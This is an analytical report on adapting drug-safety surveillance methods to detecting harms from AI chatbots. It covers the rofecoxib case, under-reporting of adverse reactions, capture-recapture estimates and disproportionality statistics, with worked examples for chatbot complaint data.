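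The first strong evidence came from a Merck trial called VIGOR, published in November 2000, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 arthritis patients. Those on rofecoxib had about 2.4 times the risk of a heart attack. But the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The trial's researchers suggested that naproxen was protective, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*.

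In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems with rofecoxib. Outside scientists urged the agency to request another safety trial, but it only required precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Canadian patients got a serious safety warning on 19 April 2002. The withdrawal followed a second trial, APPROVe, in which the risk of cardiovascular events was 1.9 times as high for patients on rofecoxib as for those on a placebo.

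| Stage | Dates | Length | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to first likely harm | May to August 1999 | 3 months | Biology |
| First likely harm to VIGOR | August 1999 to November 2000 | 15 months | Reporting |
| VIGOR to Canadian warning | November 2000 to April 2002 | 17 months | Decision |
| Warning to withdrawal | April 2002 to September 2004 | 29 months | Decision |

Of the 64 months, 46 came after VIGOR. Whether they count as detection or remedy depends on how much evidence one requires. If VIGOR was enough to confirm the signal, the remedy took nearly four years. If confirmation required the placebo trial, detection took about five years and the remedy almost no time. Either way, patients kept taking the drug during those months, and in 2003 it was the tenth most prescribed medicine in Canada, as Lexchin notes.

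Merck also controlled much of the evidence. A journal article on another of its rofecoxib trials left out some participants' deaths, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*.

Spontaneous reports did almost nothing to speed up the withdrawal of rofecoxib. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) searched the WHO's international database of these reports for *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The first report listing rofecoxib as the suspected cause of a heart attack arrived in the last quarter of 2003, and the reports became statistically unusual only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so doctors had little reason to blame a painkiller.

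Medical records could have shown the link between rofecoxib and cardiovascular harm sooner. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This method would have revealed the link with two years of data, by May 2001. That was six months after VIGOR came out, so the records would not have given the first warning. But because the method did not involve naproxen, it could have been used to test whether naproxen explained VIGOR's result.

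The two-year figure is probably optimistic. Moslemzadeh and colleagues knew which harm to look for, whereas a working system has to check many drugs for many harms and will raise false alarms. They also acknowledge that their method overestimates a drug's risk while prescriptions for it are rising, as they probably were in rofecoxib's first two years. They estimated a fourfold risk from those years, compared with a 1.8-fold risk over the whole period.

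### Which delays an AI provider could shorten

| Source of delay | In the drug record | In AI | Can the provider shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Rofecoxib's risk rose after three months of use | Emotional dependence grows over months | No, but early signs may be visible |
| Rarity | Rare-disease drugs took about eight times as long to reach a safety action | A product has few users | Partly, by pooling data |
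| Reporting | The WHO database had no heart attack report on rofecoxib until late 2003 | Relatives do not connect a death with a chatbot | Yes, if the harm is visible in conversations |
| Decision | Rofecoxib stayed on sale for 46 months after VIGOR | The provider doubts the evidence or fears the cost of acting | Yes |

Monitoring can't make a slow harm appear sooner. A provider could watch for early signs instead, such as users who spend more hours with a chatbot every week, but it would first have to show that these signs predict harm.

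A provider with few users can detect rare harms sooner by pooling data from several model versions that behave alike, or by sharing data with other companies.

The provider can save the most time on reporting, because it can search conversations for dangerous answers without waiting for a complaint. In Bowen Wan's case, a search for advice on stopping epilepsy drugs might have found the schedule that, according to her family, ChatGPT produced weeks before she died. Searching conversations would miss harm to a fraud victim who never used the model, or a security flaw that attackers exploit months after a programmer copied the code. For those harms, the provider depends on other people to notice and report them, as drug companies do.

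Decisions could also be much faster. Testers can rerun a harmful conversation the same day, whereas rofecoxib's critics waited nearly four years after VIGOR for a placebo trial to settle the question. The remedy can be milder than a withdrawal, too. Weaker evidence is enough to justify a filter on one kind of medical question, because the filter inconveniences users little and the provider can remove it if the suspicion proves wrong.

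These advantages don't guarantee a quick decision. Like Merck, an AI provider judges evidence against its own product and may prefer an innocent explanation. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend setting general guidelines on when to withdraw a drug, and suspending or restricting its use while studies continue. An AI provider could adopt both by writing down before release how many similar complaints will trigger a temporary safeguard, and who has the authority to switch it on.

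## Estimating the share of harms that is never reported

People report only some of the harms they suffer. The share they report is the reporting fraction, which equals one minus the under-reporting rate. A monitoring team needs this fraction to estimate how many people a model version has harmed and how long it will take to receive enough reports to act on.

### How many harms each report represents

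The most widely used estimate is from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006). The paper reviews 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions, then checked how many had also reached a spontaneous reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

If people report a fraction f of harms, each report represents 1/f harms on average.

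| Estimate | Under-reporting rate | Harms per report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reactions, general practice | 80% | 5 |
| All studies, lower quartile | 82% | 6 |
| Specific serious reactions to particular drugs | 85% | 7 |
| All studies, median | 94% | 17 |
| Serious reactions, hospitals | 95% | 20 |
| All studies, upper quartile | 98% | 50 |

When nearly all harms go unreported, a small difference in the under-reporting rate greatly changes the estimated number of harms. Going from 94% to 98% triples the number of harms per report. For the same reason, using an average rate can give a badly wrong total. If a provider has ten complaints about each of two types of harm, with under-reporting rates of 82% and 98%, the complaints represent about 56 and 500 harms, or 556 in all. Applying the average rate of 90% to all 20 complaints would give only 200.

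Under-reporting also lengthens the wait for a signal. With N users and a yearly harm rate of r per user, the average wait for k cases was k / (N × r) years. Only a fraction f of cases lead to a report, so

average wait for k reports = k / (N × r × f) years

If people report only 6% of cases, the wait for three reports about the drug that harms 1 in 10,000 of its 500,000 users each year grows from about three weeks to a year. Underreporting matters less for a very popular AI model. At the same reporting rate, a harm that occurs once in 10 million user-weeks would still produce about four reports a week if the model had 700 million weekly users. With 1 million weekly users, three reports would take almost ten years.

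These rates may be too low, because even an intensive search misses some reactions. They also describe reactions that researchers thought worth studying, and people report mild reactions far less often. For *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (2022), Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues telephoned 458 patients in Peru who were using either glaucoma drops or artificial tears. The patients described 129 reactions, all mild. Over five and a half years, the manufacturer had received 101 spontaneous reports from more than 300 million daily doses sold in Latin America and the Caribbean. Allowing for the amount of use, that is about one report for every 16,600 reactions to the glaucoma drops and one for every 28,000 reactions to the artificial tears. The calculation assumes that patients used every dose sold, so it probably exaggerates underreporting,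 but correcting for this would not bring the figure near 17 reactions per report.

### Severe harms also go unreported

Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which large areas of skin detach. Doctors can hardly overlook it, yet Canada's national reporting programme received only 25 reports of it between 1995 and 2000.

*Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, 2004) compared those reports with two other counts. Fourteen of Canada's 22 burn centres admitted 250 patients with toxic epidermal necrolysis, which gives a reporting fraction of 10%. Hospital discharge records listed 4,349 admissions under a diagnostic code that also covers other skin conditions. The researchers estimated that 15.5% of these, or 674, were for the condition, which gives a reporting fraction of 4%. The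 first figure is too high if the other eight centres also treated cases. The second depends heavily on the 15.5% estimate. If the true share were 10%, the reporting fraction would be about 6%.

Doctors may not report some drug reactions partly because they already know about them. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 76% of doctors gave this as a reason for not reporting, 71% said the reaction was too trivial, and 66% were unsure the drug had caused it. Of these reasons, only triviality becomes weaker as harm becomes more severe.

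Reporting rates for severe reactions are higher in some hospitals. In three Australian studies that Aung and colleagues reviewed, staff reported between 44% and 72% of severe skin reactions and anaphylaxis. In at least one of these studies, the reports went to the hospital's own system, which is probably easier than writing to a national agency. Low reporting is therefore not inevitable, and a chatbot provider has some control over the reporting rate because it can put a complaint form beside every answer.

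### What stops people from reporting

Health professionals file most reports of adverse drug reactions. Patients filed only 9% in 2014, according to *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023). The most common obstacle, found in ten of the 13 studies reviewed, was ignorance. Patients did not recognise the reaction, or did not know that they could report it or how. Six studies found complacency, mostly a belief that only safe drugs reach the market, and six found that patients thought reporting took too much time or effort. Other patients left it to their doctor, had already recovered, or had heard nothing back after an earlier report.

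In all three studies that found a link between education and reporting, better-educated patients were more likely to report harms. People who don't report harms probably don't answer surveys about reporting either, so the evidence probably underrepresents them. The largest study had a response rate of 6%.

Most of these obstacles would apply to chatbots. A complaint button makes reporting easier, but it does not help a user who never connects the harm with the chatbot or who assumes the company can already see the problem. Chatbot users also have no equivalent of the doctor, who works outside the company and whose job includes noticing the harm. For harms that only the user could recognise, a reporting fraction below 6% would not be surprising.

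### Novelty and publicity

The reporting fraction changes over time. Doctors are more willing to report something new. In the survey that Aung and colleagues cite, 81% would probably report a serious unknown reaction to a new drug, and 65% would probably report a serious reaction that was already known. Spontaneous reports about the glaucoma drops show the same preference in practice. Reactions missing from the label made up 25% of those reports, but only 3% of the reactions that patients described by telephone.

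Sources disagree on whether reports also decline as a drug ages. The traditional view is that reports surge after launch and drop sharply after about two years, a pattern called the Weber effect. A study by the data company AdverseEvents found no such pattern in FDA data, according to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace*. With AI models, reporting probably depends more on how new the harm is than on how new the version is. Users know that chatbots make things up, so few will report another invented fact, even from a new model.

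Publicity can change reporting much faster. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic brand of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) tracked reports to the national monitoring centre as the press covered patients' complaints. The centre received 6 reports a month before the coverage, an average of 25.5 during newspaper coverage in early 2018, and 79 during television coverage later that year. Reports then fell back to about the original level. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

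The researchers attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a treatment to harm them develop symptoms or blame it for symptoms they already had. Greater willingness to report could also explain it. Reports rose 13-fold, so willingness alone could explain the rise if the reporting fraction went from 1% to 13%, which is plausible, or from 6% to 79%, which is much less so. Without knowing the original fraction, one cannot tell from the number of reports how much of the rise came from new symptoms.

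Two changes to the thyroid drug levothyroxine show how much the reporting of harms depends on whether people know that a product has changed. When a new formula of the French brand Levothyrox came out in 2017, with different inactive ingredients and wide media coverage, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects. These made up 42% of all adverse effects reported in France that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, and researchers could find no pharmacological explanation. In Israel, another brand of the drug, Eltroxin, was reformulated in 2011 without doctors' knowledge. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, patients came to their doctors with symptoms of thyroid imbalance, but the doctors did not suspect the new formula, and only some of the cases reached the health ministry. When a provider updates a model without announcing it, chatbot users, like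 those doctors, don't know that the product has changed.

Official warnings and lawsuits have similar effects. French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after publicity about it in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, wrote that 65% of 27,918 reports the FDA had received about the stomach drug metoclopramide by 2018 were related to litigation. Such a surge in reports can also hide other harms from analysts who look for disproportionality, which is when a harm makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports.

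### Why a changing fraction misleads more than a low one

The number of reports is a product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting fraction

If the reporting fraction is low but constant, it cancels out when the provider compares one version with another. Suppose an old version harms 200 users a week and its replacement, with the same number of users, harms 100. If users report 6% of harms, reports fall from 12 a week to 6, and the provider correctly concludes that the harm has halved. If they report 2%, reports fall from 4 to 2, and the provider reaches the same conclusion but needs more weeks to be sure.

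If a news story raises the reporting fraction from 6% to 24% just as the new version comes out, reports double from 12 a week to 24, even though the harm has halved. A provider that relies on the number of reports will wrongly conclude that harm has risen, and more data will only make it more confident in that mistake. It can make the opposite mistake if harm rises while users lose interest in reporting.

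National statistics have the same ambiguity. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?* (Lexchin, 2015), serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, growing four times faster than the number of prescriptions. We can't tell from these counts whether drugs became more dangerous or people became more willing to report reactions.

A partial correction is to compare the growth in reports about one product with the growth in reports about all products. Strom, Spetko and colleagues (2026), in *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents*, did this for the tiny gas-filled spheres that doctors inject to make heart scans clearer. Serious reports about the spheres rose from 50 in 2014 to 350 in 2023, while serious reports about all products rose by 67%. A 67% rise would have taken the 50 reports to about 84, so the general rise accounts for about 34 of the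 300 extra reports, or 11%.

An AI provider could use complaints about unrelated subjects, such as billing, as its background rate. This corrects for changes that affect all complaints, such as a more visible complaint button, but not for a news story about one harm or growth in the use of one product. Either could explain much of the other 89% in the ultrasound case.

### Press reports and mandatory reports of self-driving car incidents

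The closest comparable measurement for AI concerns self-driving cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from press reports, with collision reports from California, which requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report a collision within ten days.

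From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded 0 to 4 self-driving incidents a month, while California recorded 0 to 22 collisions a month. The two counts hardly moved together, with a correlation of 0.123. Late press coverage does not explain this, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant correlation.

Abraham and colleagues also used each record separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", in which incidents are increasing quickly. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. On the usual scale for agreement, Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, that is 0.062. (The paper counts 85 months in this period, although the calendar gives 74.)

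The two sources count different things, so dividing the first count by the second does not give a reporting fraction. The database includes incidents from anywhere, including some with cars that a human driver was supervising and some that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. California counts every reportable collision by companies testing there, whether or not a journalist noticed. An incident can therefore belong in one record and not the other even if everyone reports perfectly. Calculating a true reporting fraction would require one definition of the event and a check of which individual collisions appear in both records.

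The comparison is still good evidence that press-based counts are a poor guide to trends. After Cruise suspended its self-driving cars in October 2023, its collisions in the California record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the press coverage.

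The delay before an incident was reported also varied with the kind of harm. It averaged 170 days for self-driving cars and 17 days for deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio) after 2021. The median for deepfakes was lower, at 1 day, because a few very late reports raise a mean far more than a median. Deepfakes may be reported sooner because they are often made to be seen, whereas harm in a private conversation with a chatbot has no such audience. These delays cover only incidents that eventually reached the database.

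### Estimating the fraction from two incomplete sources

Mittmann and colleagues had to treat their second count as if it were complete. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists developed for counting wild animals, lets both sources be incomplete. It needs two lists of cases and the number that appear on both:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here N is the estimated total number of cases, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases on the first and second lists, and m is the number on both. If the second list contains a tenth of the cases on the first, it probably contains a tenth of all cases, so the total is about ten times the length of the second list.

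Suppose an AI provider wants to know how many users its chatbot harmed in one month with bad advice about medicines. Its complaint form produces 60 confirmed cases. Separately, reviewers search stored conversations for users who describe such harm and confirm 200 cases. Twelve users are in both sets of cases.

N = 60 × 200 / 12 = 1,000

The provider knows of 248 different cases (60 + 200 − 12), so about 750 are on neither list. The reporting fraction for the complaint form is 60 / 1,000, or 6%. This equals m / n₂, since 12 of the 200 users whom the reviewers found had complained.

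The estimate is rough because it relies on only 12 matches. With 12 out of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the reporting fraction runs from about 3.5% to 10%, which puts the total between about 600 and 1,700. If there are no matches, the formula can't be used because it divides by zero.

A more serious problem is that the two lists must be independent, meaning that being on one makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Obvious harms tend to be on both. Suppose there were really 2,000 cases, of which 400 were obvious and 1,600 subtle:

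| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Users who complain | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Cases that reviewers find | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Expected number on both lists | 19.2 | 0.3 | 19.5 |

The lists are as long as before, but the overlap is now about 20, almost all of it obvious cases. The formula therefore gives about 600, less than a third of the true number. Applying it separately to obvious and subtle cases would solve this in theory, but the expected overlap among subtle cases is only 0.3. Usually no subtle case would be on both lists, so the formula would give no estimate for subtle cases, which are the larger group.

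One list can also directly affect what goes on the other. If reviewers start their search from conversations that users complained about, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. If they skip those conversations because the support team has already dealt with them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. With 4 matches instead of 12, the estimated total would be 3,000.

Errors in the lists also change the estimate. If some users complain anonymously and the provider recognises only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 1,500. If half of the reviewers' 200 cases turn out not to be real harms, and none of those was a match, it falls to 500. The lists must also cover the same version and period, because a complaint about a version the reviewers did not search cannot match any of their cases. The total excludes harms that neither source could have found, such as fraud against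 people who never used the chatbot.

The best way to make the lists independent is to choose one of them at random. A provider could survey randomly selected users about harm and check which of those affected had complained. A user's chance of selection would then not depend on how obvious the harm was, although the users who answer may still differ from those who do not. Even a large survey would find few cases of a rare harm. If 1 in 10,000 users suffers a harm, a survey with 100,000 answers would find about ten cases, and at a reporting fraction of 6% there would be a roughly even chance that none of those ten users had complained.

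## Screening reports for harms that stand out

A provider must notice a type of harm among thousands of complaints about other things before it can estimate how many people a version has harmed in that way. The FDA receives about two million reports a year and uses data mining to find possible safety problems in them sooner.

Screeners usually look for disproportionality by comparing a harm's share of one product's reports with its share of other products' reports. The idea predates the software now used to apply it. In 1968, Canada's reporting programme had a cabinet with a separate slot for each combination of drug and harm, according to a guide to signal detection by CIOMS (2010), an international council of medical organisations. Coloured tabs marked severe or unusual reports, so staff could see where such reports were accumulating.

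### The two-by-two table

Suppose a provider has 400 reports about a new version of its chatbot, and 12 of them concern dangerous advice about medicines. It also has 8,000 reports about its other versions, and 60 of those concern the same harm.

| | Dangerous advice about medicines | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | A = 12 | B = 388 | 400 |
| Other versions | C = 60 | D = 7,940 | 8,000 |
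| Total | 72 | 8,328 | 8,400 |

The harm makes up 3% of reports about the new version and 0.75% of reports about the others. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)] = 0.03 / 0.0075 = 4.0

If the new version were like the others, only about 3 of its 400 reports would concern this harm.

The provider doesn't need to know how many people use each version, because the other complaints serve as a rough substitute for exposure. Under-reporting doesn't change the PRR if it affects all complaints equally. If users of the new version are half as likely to complain about anything, A and B both halve and the PRR is still 4.0. The PRR becomes misleading if users become less likely to report one harm but not the others. CIOMS calls the method's assumptions about reporting weak, because counter-examples are easy to find.

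A high ratio is therefore only a reason to review the reports. It becomes a signal if the reviewers find enough in them to justify an investigation.

### Four statistics and their thresholds

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (A × D) / (B × C) = (12 × 7,940) / (388 × 60) = 4.1

When a harm is a small part of all reports, the ROR and PRR are nearly equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR comes from

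ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D)

and runs from 2.2 to 7.7. The term 1/A supplies about four-fifths of the sum under the root, so the precision depends mostly on how many people have reported this harm in the new version.

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports with the number expected if version and harm were unrelated. The expected number, E, is the new version's reports multiplied by the harm's share of the whole database: 400 × 72 / 8,400 = 3.43. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, gives the usual formula, which adds half a report to both numbers:

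IC = log₂[(A + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5 / 3.93) = 1.7

An IC of 0 means that reports are as frequent as expected, 1 means twice as frequent, and 2 means four times. Its lower 95% limit, called IC025, is

IC025 = IC − 3.3 × (A + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (A + 0.5)^(−3/2) = 0.7

The empirical Bayes method also compares A with E, but uses the rest of the database to determine how much weight to give the result. The version the FDA uses, the multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker, estimates how widely the ratio A/E varies across all pairs of product and harm, then combines that distribution with the data on the pair in question. It outputs an average ratio, EBGM, and a lower limit, EB05, which the true ratio has a 5% chance of falling below.

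An exact calculation needs the whole database, but a simplified one shows the effect. Suppose the other pairs justify adding two to both the actual and the expected number of reports for every pair. In the example, the ratio A/E is 12 / 3.43 = 3.5, but with these additions EBGM is about 2.5 and EB05 about 1.6.

The thresholds below come from *Adverse Event Signals Associated with Beta-Lactamase Inhibitors*, a study of antibiotic combinations. Chi-squared measures how poorly chance explains a difference, and chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more about 5% of the time.

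| Statistic | Usual threshold | Worked example | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and chi-squared of at least 4 | 4.0, with 12 reports and chi-squared of 23 | Yes |
| ROR | Lower limit above 1 | 4.1, lower limit 2.2 | Yes |
| IC | Lower limit above 0 | 1.7, lower limit 0.7 | Yes |
| Empirical Bayes | Lower limit above 2 | 2.5, lower limit 1.6 | No |

The empirical Bayes method fails to flag the harm mainly because its threshold is stricter. The ROR and IC thresholds require good evidence of more reports than expected, while EB05 above 2 requires good evidence of at least twice as many as expected. If the EB05 threshold were 1, all four methods would flag the harm. Researchers also choose different thresholds. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* required a PRR of at least 3, and CIOMS notes that no standard exists for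 choosing one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more harms to be missed.

### The cost of caution for a new version

The IC and the empirical Bayes method pull ratios towards 1, which means no effect, because ratios based on few reports are unreliable. If a database holds 1,000 pairs of version and harm that each have an expected count of 0.1, chance alone will give about 95 of them at least one report, and so a ratio of 10 or more. Adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts turns 1 / 0.1 into 1.5 / 0.6, which is 2.5. The same correction hardly changes a ratio based on many reports, such as 100 / 10, which becomes 9.6.

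This caution slows detection. *Ocular adverse events associated with anti-VEGF therapy* says that the PRR and ROR are sensitive but produce false alarms when reports are few, while Bayesian methods are more specific but slower. To show how much slower, the table assumes that the 400 reports about the new version arrived evenly over four weeks, with 3% of them about medicines each week. It gives each statistic with its lower limit in brackets, using the same simplified empirical Bayes calculation.

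| | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of the harm | 3 of 100 | 6 of 200 | 12 of 400 |
| PRR | 4.0 (1.3) | 4.0 (1.7) | 4.0 (2.2) |
| ROR | 4.1 (1.3) | 4.1 (1.7) | 4.1 (2.2) |
| IC | 1.5 (−0.6) | 1.6 (0.2) | 1.7 (0.7) |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.6 (0.7) | 2.1 (1.1) | 2.5 (1.6) |

The lower limits of the PRR and ROR are above 1 after one week. The IC passes its threshold after two weeks, and the empirical Bayes method still hasn't passed its threshold after four. If use of the version is past its peak and halves every six weeks, 11% of the remaining use happens during a one-week delay and 37% during a four-week delay.

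The early flag rests on only three reports. A new version that was no worse than the others would still have about a 4% chance of receiving three or more such reports among its first 100. A provider that checked 50 harms of this frequency would therefore expect about two false flags in the first week. Reading a few extra sets of reports is worth the effort for harms that can kill, but the provider can wait for the IC for harms such as invented citations.

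Drug data may not reveal a delay as short as two weeks, because a method that is two weeks slower will usually still reach its threshold in the same quarter. Farquhar compared the IC and PRR on 23 pairs of drug and harm in Australian reports, in *Change-Point Detection Complements Disproportionality Analysis for Emerging Adverse Events in Established Drugs*. The IC crossed its threshold in the same quarter as the PRR for 21 pairs and earlier for the other two.

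### How well screening worked on past drug harms

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested whether the PRR would have found harms sooner than its usual procedures did. *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), by Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues, applied the PRR retrospectively to European reports on 191 products. To flag a reaction, the EMA required at least three reports and a PRR with a lower 95% confidence limit above 1. Between September 2003 and March 2007, 405 medically important reactions were added to the official information for these products.

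The PRR would have flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) earlier than the usual procedures, by an average of 2.45 years. It flagged 79 later and 109 not at all during the study. If the other 188 are counted as no gain, the average gain over all 405 is 1.3 years. That is about 11 half-lives of an AI model, using Vercel's figure of six weeks per half-life.

Screening also produced 1,561 flags that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each reaction found earlier. Some of the other flags may have been real harms that regulators had not yet recognised, so this ratio probably overstates the wasted effort. Alvarez and colleagues concluded that screening should supplement the usual procedures.

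Complaints about a chatbot will often resemble posts on a patient forum more than a doctor's report. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* tested the usual thresholds on such posts, using 422 pairs of drug and event, and compared the results with the WHO's international database. Sensitivity is the share of true signals that a rule flags, and specificity is the share of other pairs that it does not flag.

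| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR at least 2, with 3 reports and chi-squared of at least 4 | 31.9% | 94.0% | 67.9% |
| Lower limit of ROR at least 1 | 37.0% | 87.9% | 66.3% |
| Lower limit of IC above 0 | 33.3% | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| EB05 at least 2 | 29.0% | 95.5% | 62.5% |

All four rules missed more than 60% of the signals, which matters more than the differences between them. *Statistical Signal Detection Algorithm in Safety Data*, a comparison by the drug company Biogen, also found that no method was best throughout. Performance varied between products and depended on the thresholds.

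### What faster reporting would have changed

Statistical screening can't detect a harm before reports of it arrive. Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, estimated how much late reports delayed detection. They calculated the PRR, ROR and IC every three months from US reports for six drugs with well-publicised harms. Three of the harms were on the label at launch and three were not. They then repeated the calculation as if each late report of the harm had reached the FDA 15 days after the reaction began. The table gives the results for the ROR, which detected the harm first, or tied for first, for all six drugs.

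| Drug and harm | On the label at launch? | Launch to flag | With reports after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin, muscle breakdown | Yes | 5–7 months | 0–1 months |
| Aripiprazole, neuroleptic malignant syndrome | Yes | 2–4 months | 2–4 months |
| Teriparatide, high blood calcium | Yes | 5–7 months | 2–4 months |
| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | No | 18–20 months | 9–11 months |
| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | No | 19–21 months | 10–12 months |
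| Exenatide, pancreatitis | No | 33–35 months | 0–2 months |

The rosuvastatin flag would have come 4 to 7 months earlier with either the PRR or the ROR. For the three harms missing from the label, the flags would have come 7 to 41 months earlier, depending on the drug and the statistic. The median wait between the start of a reaction and its report was 99 to 126 days for the labelled harms and 173 to 328 days for the others. Doctors who don't know that a drug can cause a reaction take longer to suspect it. The choice of statistic mattered much less, though the IC was one quarter later than the ROR for five of the six drugs.

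The estimated gains for unlabelled harms are probably too large. Of the 328 reports of pancreatitis with exenatide, 284 arrived in or after the quarter in which the FDA issued its first alert. Many of the doctors and patients who sent them may have suspected the drug only because of the alert, so they couldn't have reported the reaction within 15 days. The paper also mentions moving only the reports of the six harms to earlier dates. If the drugs' other reports kept their original dates, the early ratios were too high.

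Even under these generous assumptions, the delay for telithromycin and varenicline is 9 to 12 months. Nine months after its peak, a model version whose use halves every six weeks has about 1% of its peak use left. However, a popular chatbot would collect reports faster than a new antibiotic does.

### How the ratio can mislead

One heavily reported problem can hide another, an effect called masking. Suppose 800 users also complain that the new version has an irritating tone. The version now has 1,200 reports, and the 12 about medicines make up 1% of them. The PRR falls from 4.0 to 1.3, although the advice is as dangerous as before.

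Reports about the comparison group can also mask a harm. If news of a death leads 300 more users of an older version to report dangerous advice about medicines, the other versions have 360 such reports among 8,300, and the PRR for the new version falls to 0.7. Analysts can correct both errors by recalculating without the complaints about tone or without the older version. They should routinely recalculate without each of the largest groups of reports, since a masked harm produces no signal that would prompt them to check.

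How often masking matters depends on the database. When Farquhar removed COVID-19 vaccine reports from the Australian data, the dates of all 23 signals stayed the same. Masking is probably more common in a chatbot provider's data, which cover fewer products and can fill up with complaints about a single update.

Publicity can have the opposite effect and create a flag. Suppose a news story about the new version makes its users four times as likely to report dangerous advice about medicines. Without the story, there would have been 3 such reports among 391, and the PRR would have been 1.0 instead of 4.0. Drug studies show that these bursts can be large. Hashiguchi and colleagues counted 123 reports of suicidal behaviour with varenicline, and 121 of them arrived in or after the quarter of the FDA's first alert. Among the three unlabelled harms, only telithromycin's crossed a threshold in a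 quarter before the alert, and only by the ROR. To check for this effect, an analyst can repeat the calculation using only reports filed before the story, though there may be few of them.

Duplicate reports also inflate the ratio. CIOMS considers them a major limitation of reporting databases, because several people or organisations may report the same event. If a user, a relative and a lawyer each reported the same four incidents, the 12 reports in the example would describe only four cases. Removing the eight duplicates leaves 4 cases among 392 reports and a PRR of 1.4, which is too low for a flag.

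Inconsistent names cause the reverse problem by splitting one product's reports into several small groups. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way* (Maciejewski and colleagues) found that a drug has an average of 16 names in the FDA's data, and grouped the reports by active ingredient. It also found diabetes listed as a side effect of diabetes drugs. Similarly, a model version that many people use for medical questions will attract more complaints about medical advice, even if its answers are no worse.

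The PRR doesn't account for the number of users, so it can also rise when the harm is no more common. Suppose an old and a new version each have a million users, and 12 users of each report dangerous advice about medicines. The old version also has 1,588 other complaints, but the new one has only 388 because the provider has fixed some billing errors. The harm's share of reports rises from 0.75% to 3% and the PRR is 4.0, although the new version is no more dangerous than the old. If an update instead doubles every kind of complaint, including those about dangerous advice, the harm's share stays the same and the PRR is 1.0.

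### Choosing the comparator

The meaning of a flag depends on which versions the new one is compared with. Suppose that 40 of the other versions' 60 reports about medicines were among the 2,000 reports on the previous version, and 20 were among the 6,000 on older ones. The harm's share is 2% for the previous version and 0.33% for the older ones. Compared with the previous version, the new one has a PRR of 1.5 and is not flagged. Compared with the older versions, it has a PRR of 9.0. The problem probably began with the previous version. A provider that compares each version only with its predecessor can miss a harm that grows slightly with each release.

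The choice of comparison group can determine whether a borderline result is statistically significant. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* examined whether two cancer drugs had more pneumonia reports when used together than expected from their separate records. The score was 1.50, where 1 means no excess, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 2.12. When the comparison group was limited to patients on daratumumab for relapsed disease, the score was 1.43, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.07. The estimate barely changed, but the result was no longer statistically significant. Reviewers should therefore consider the size of an excess as well as whether it passes the threshold.

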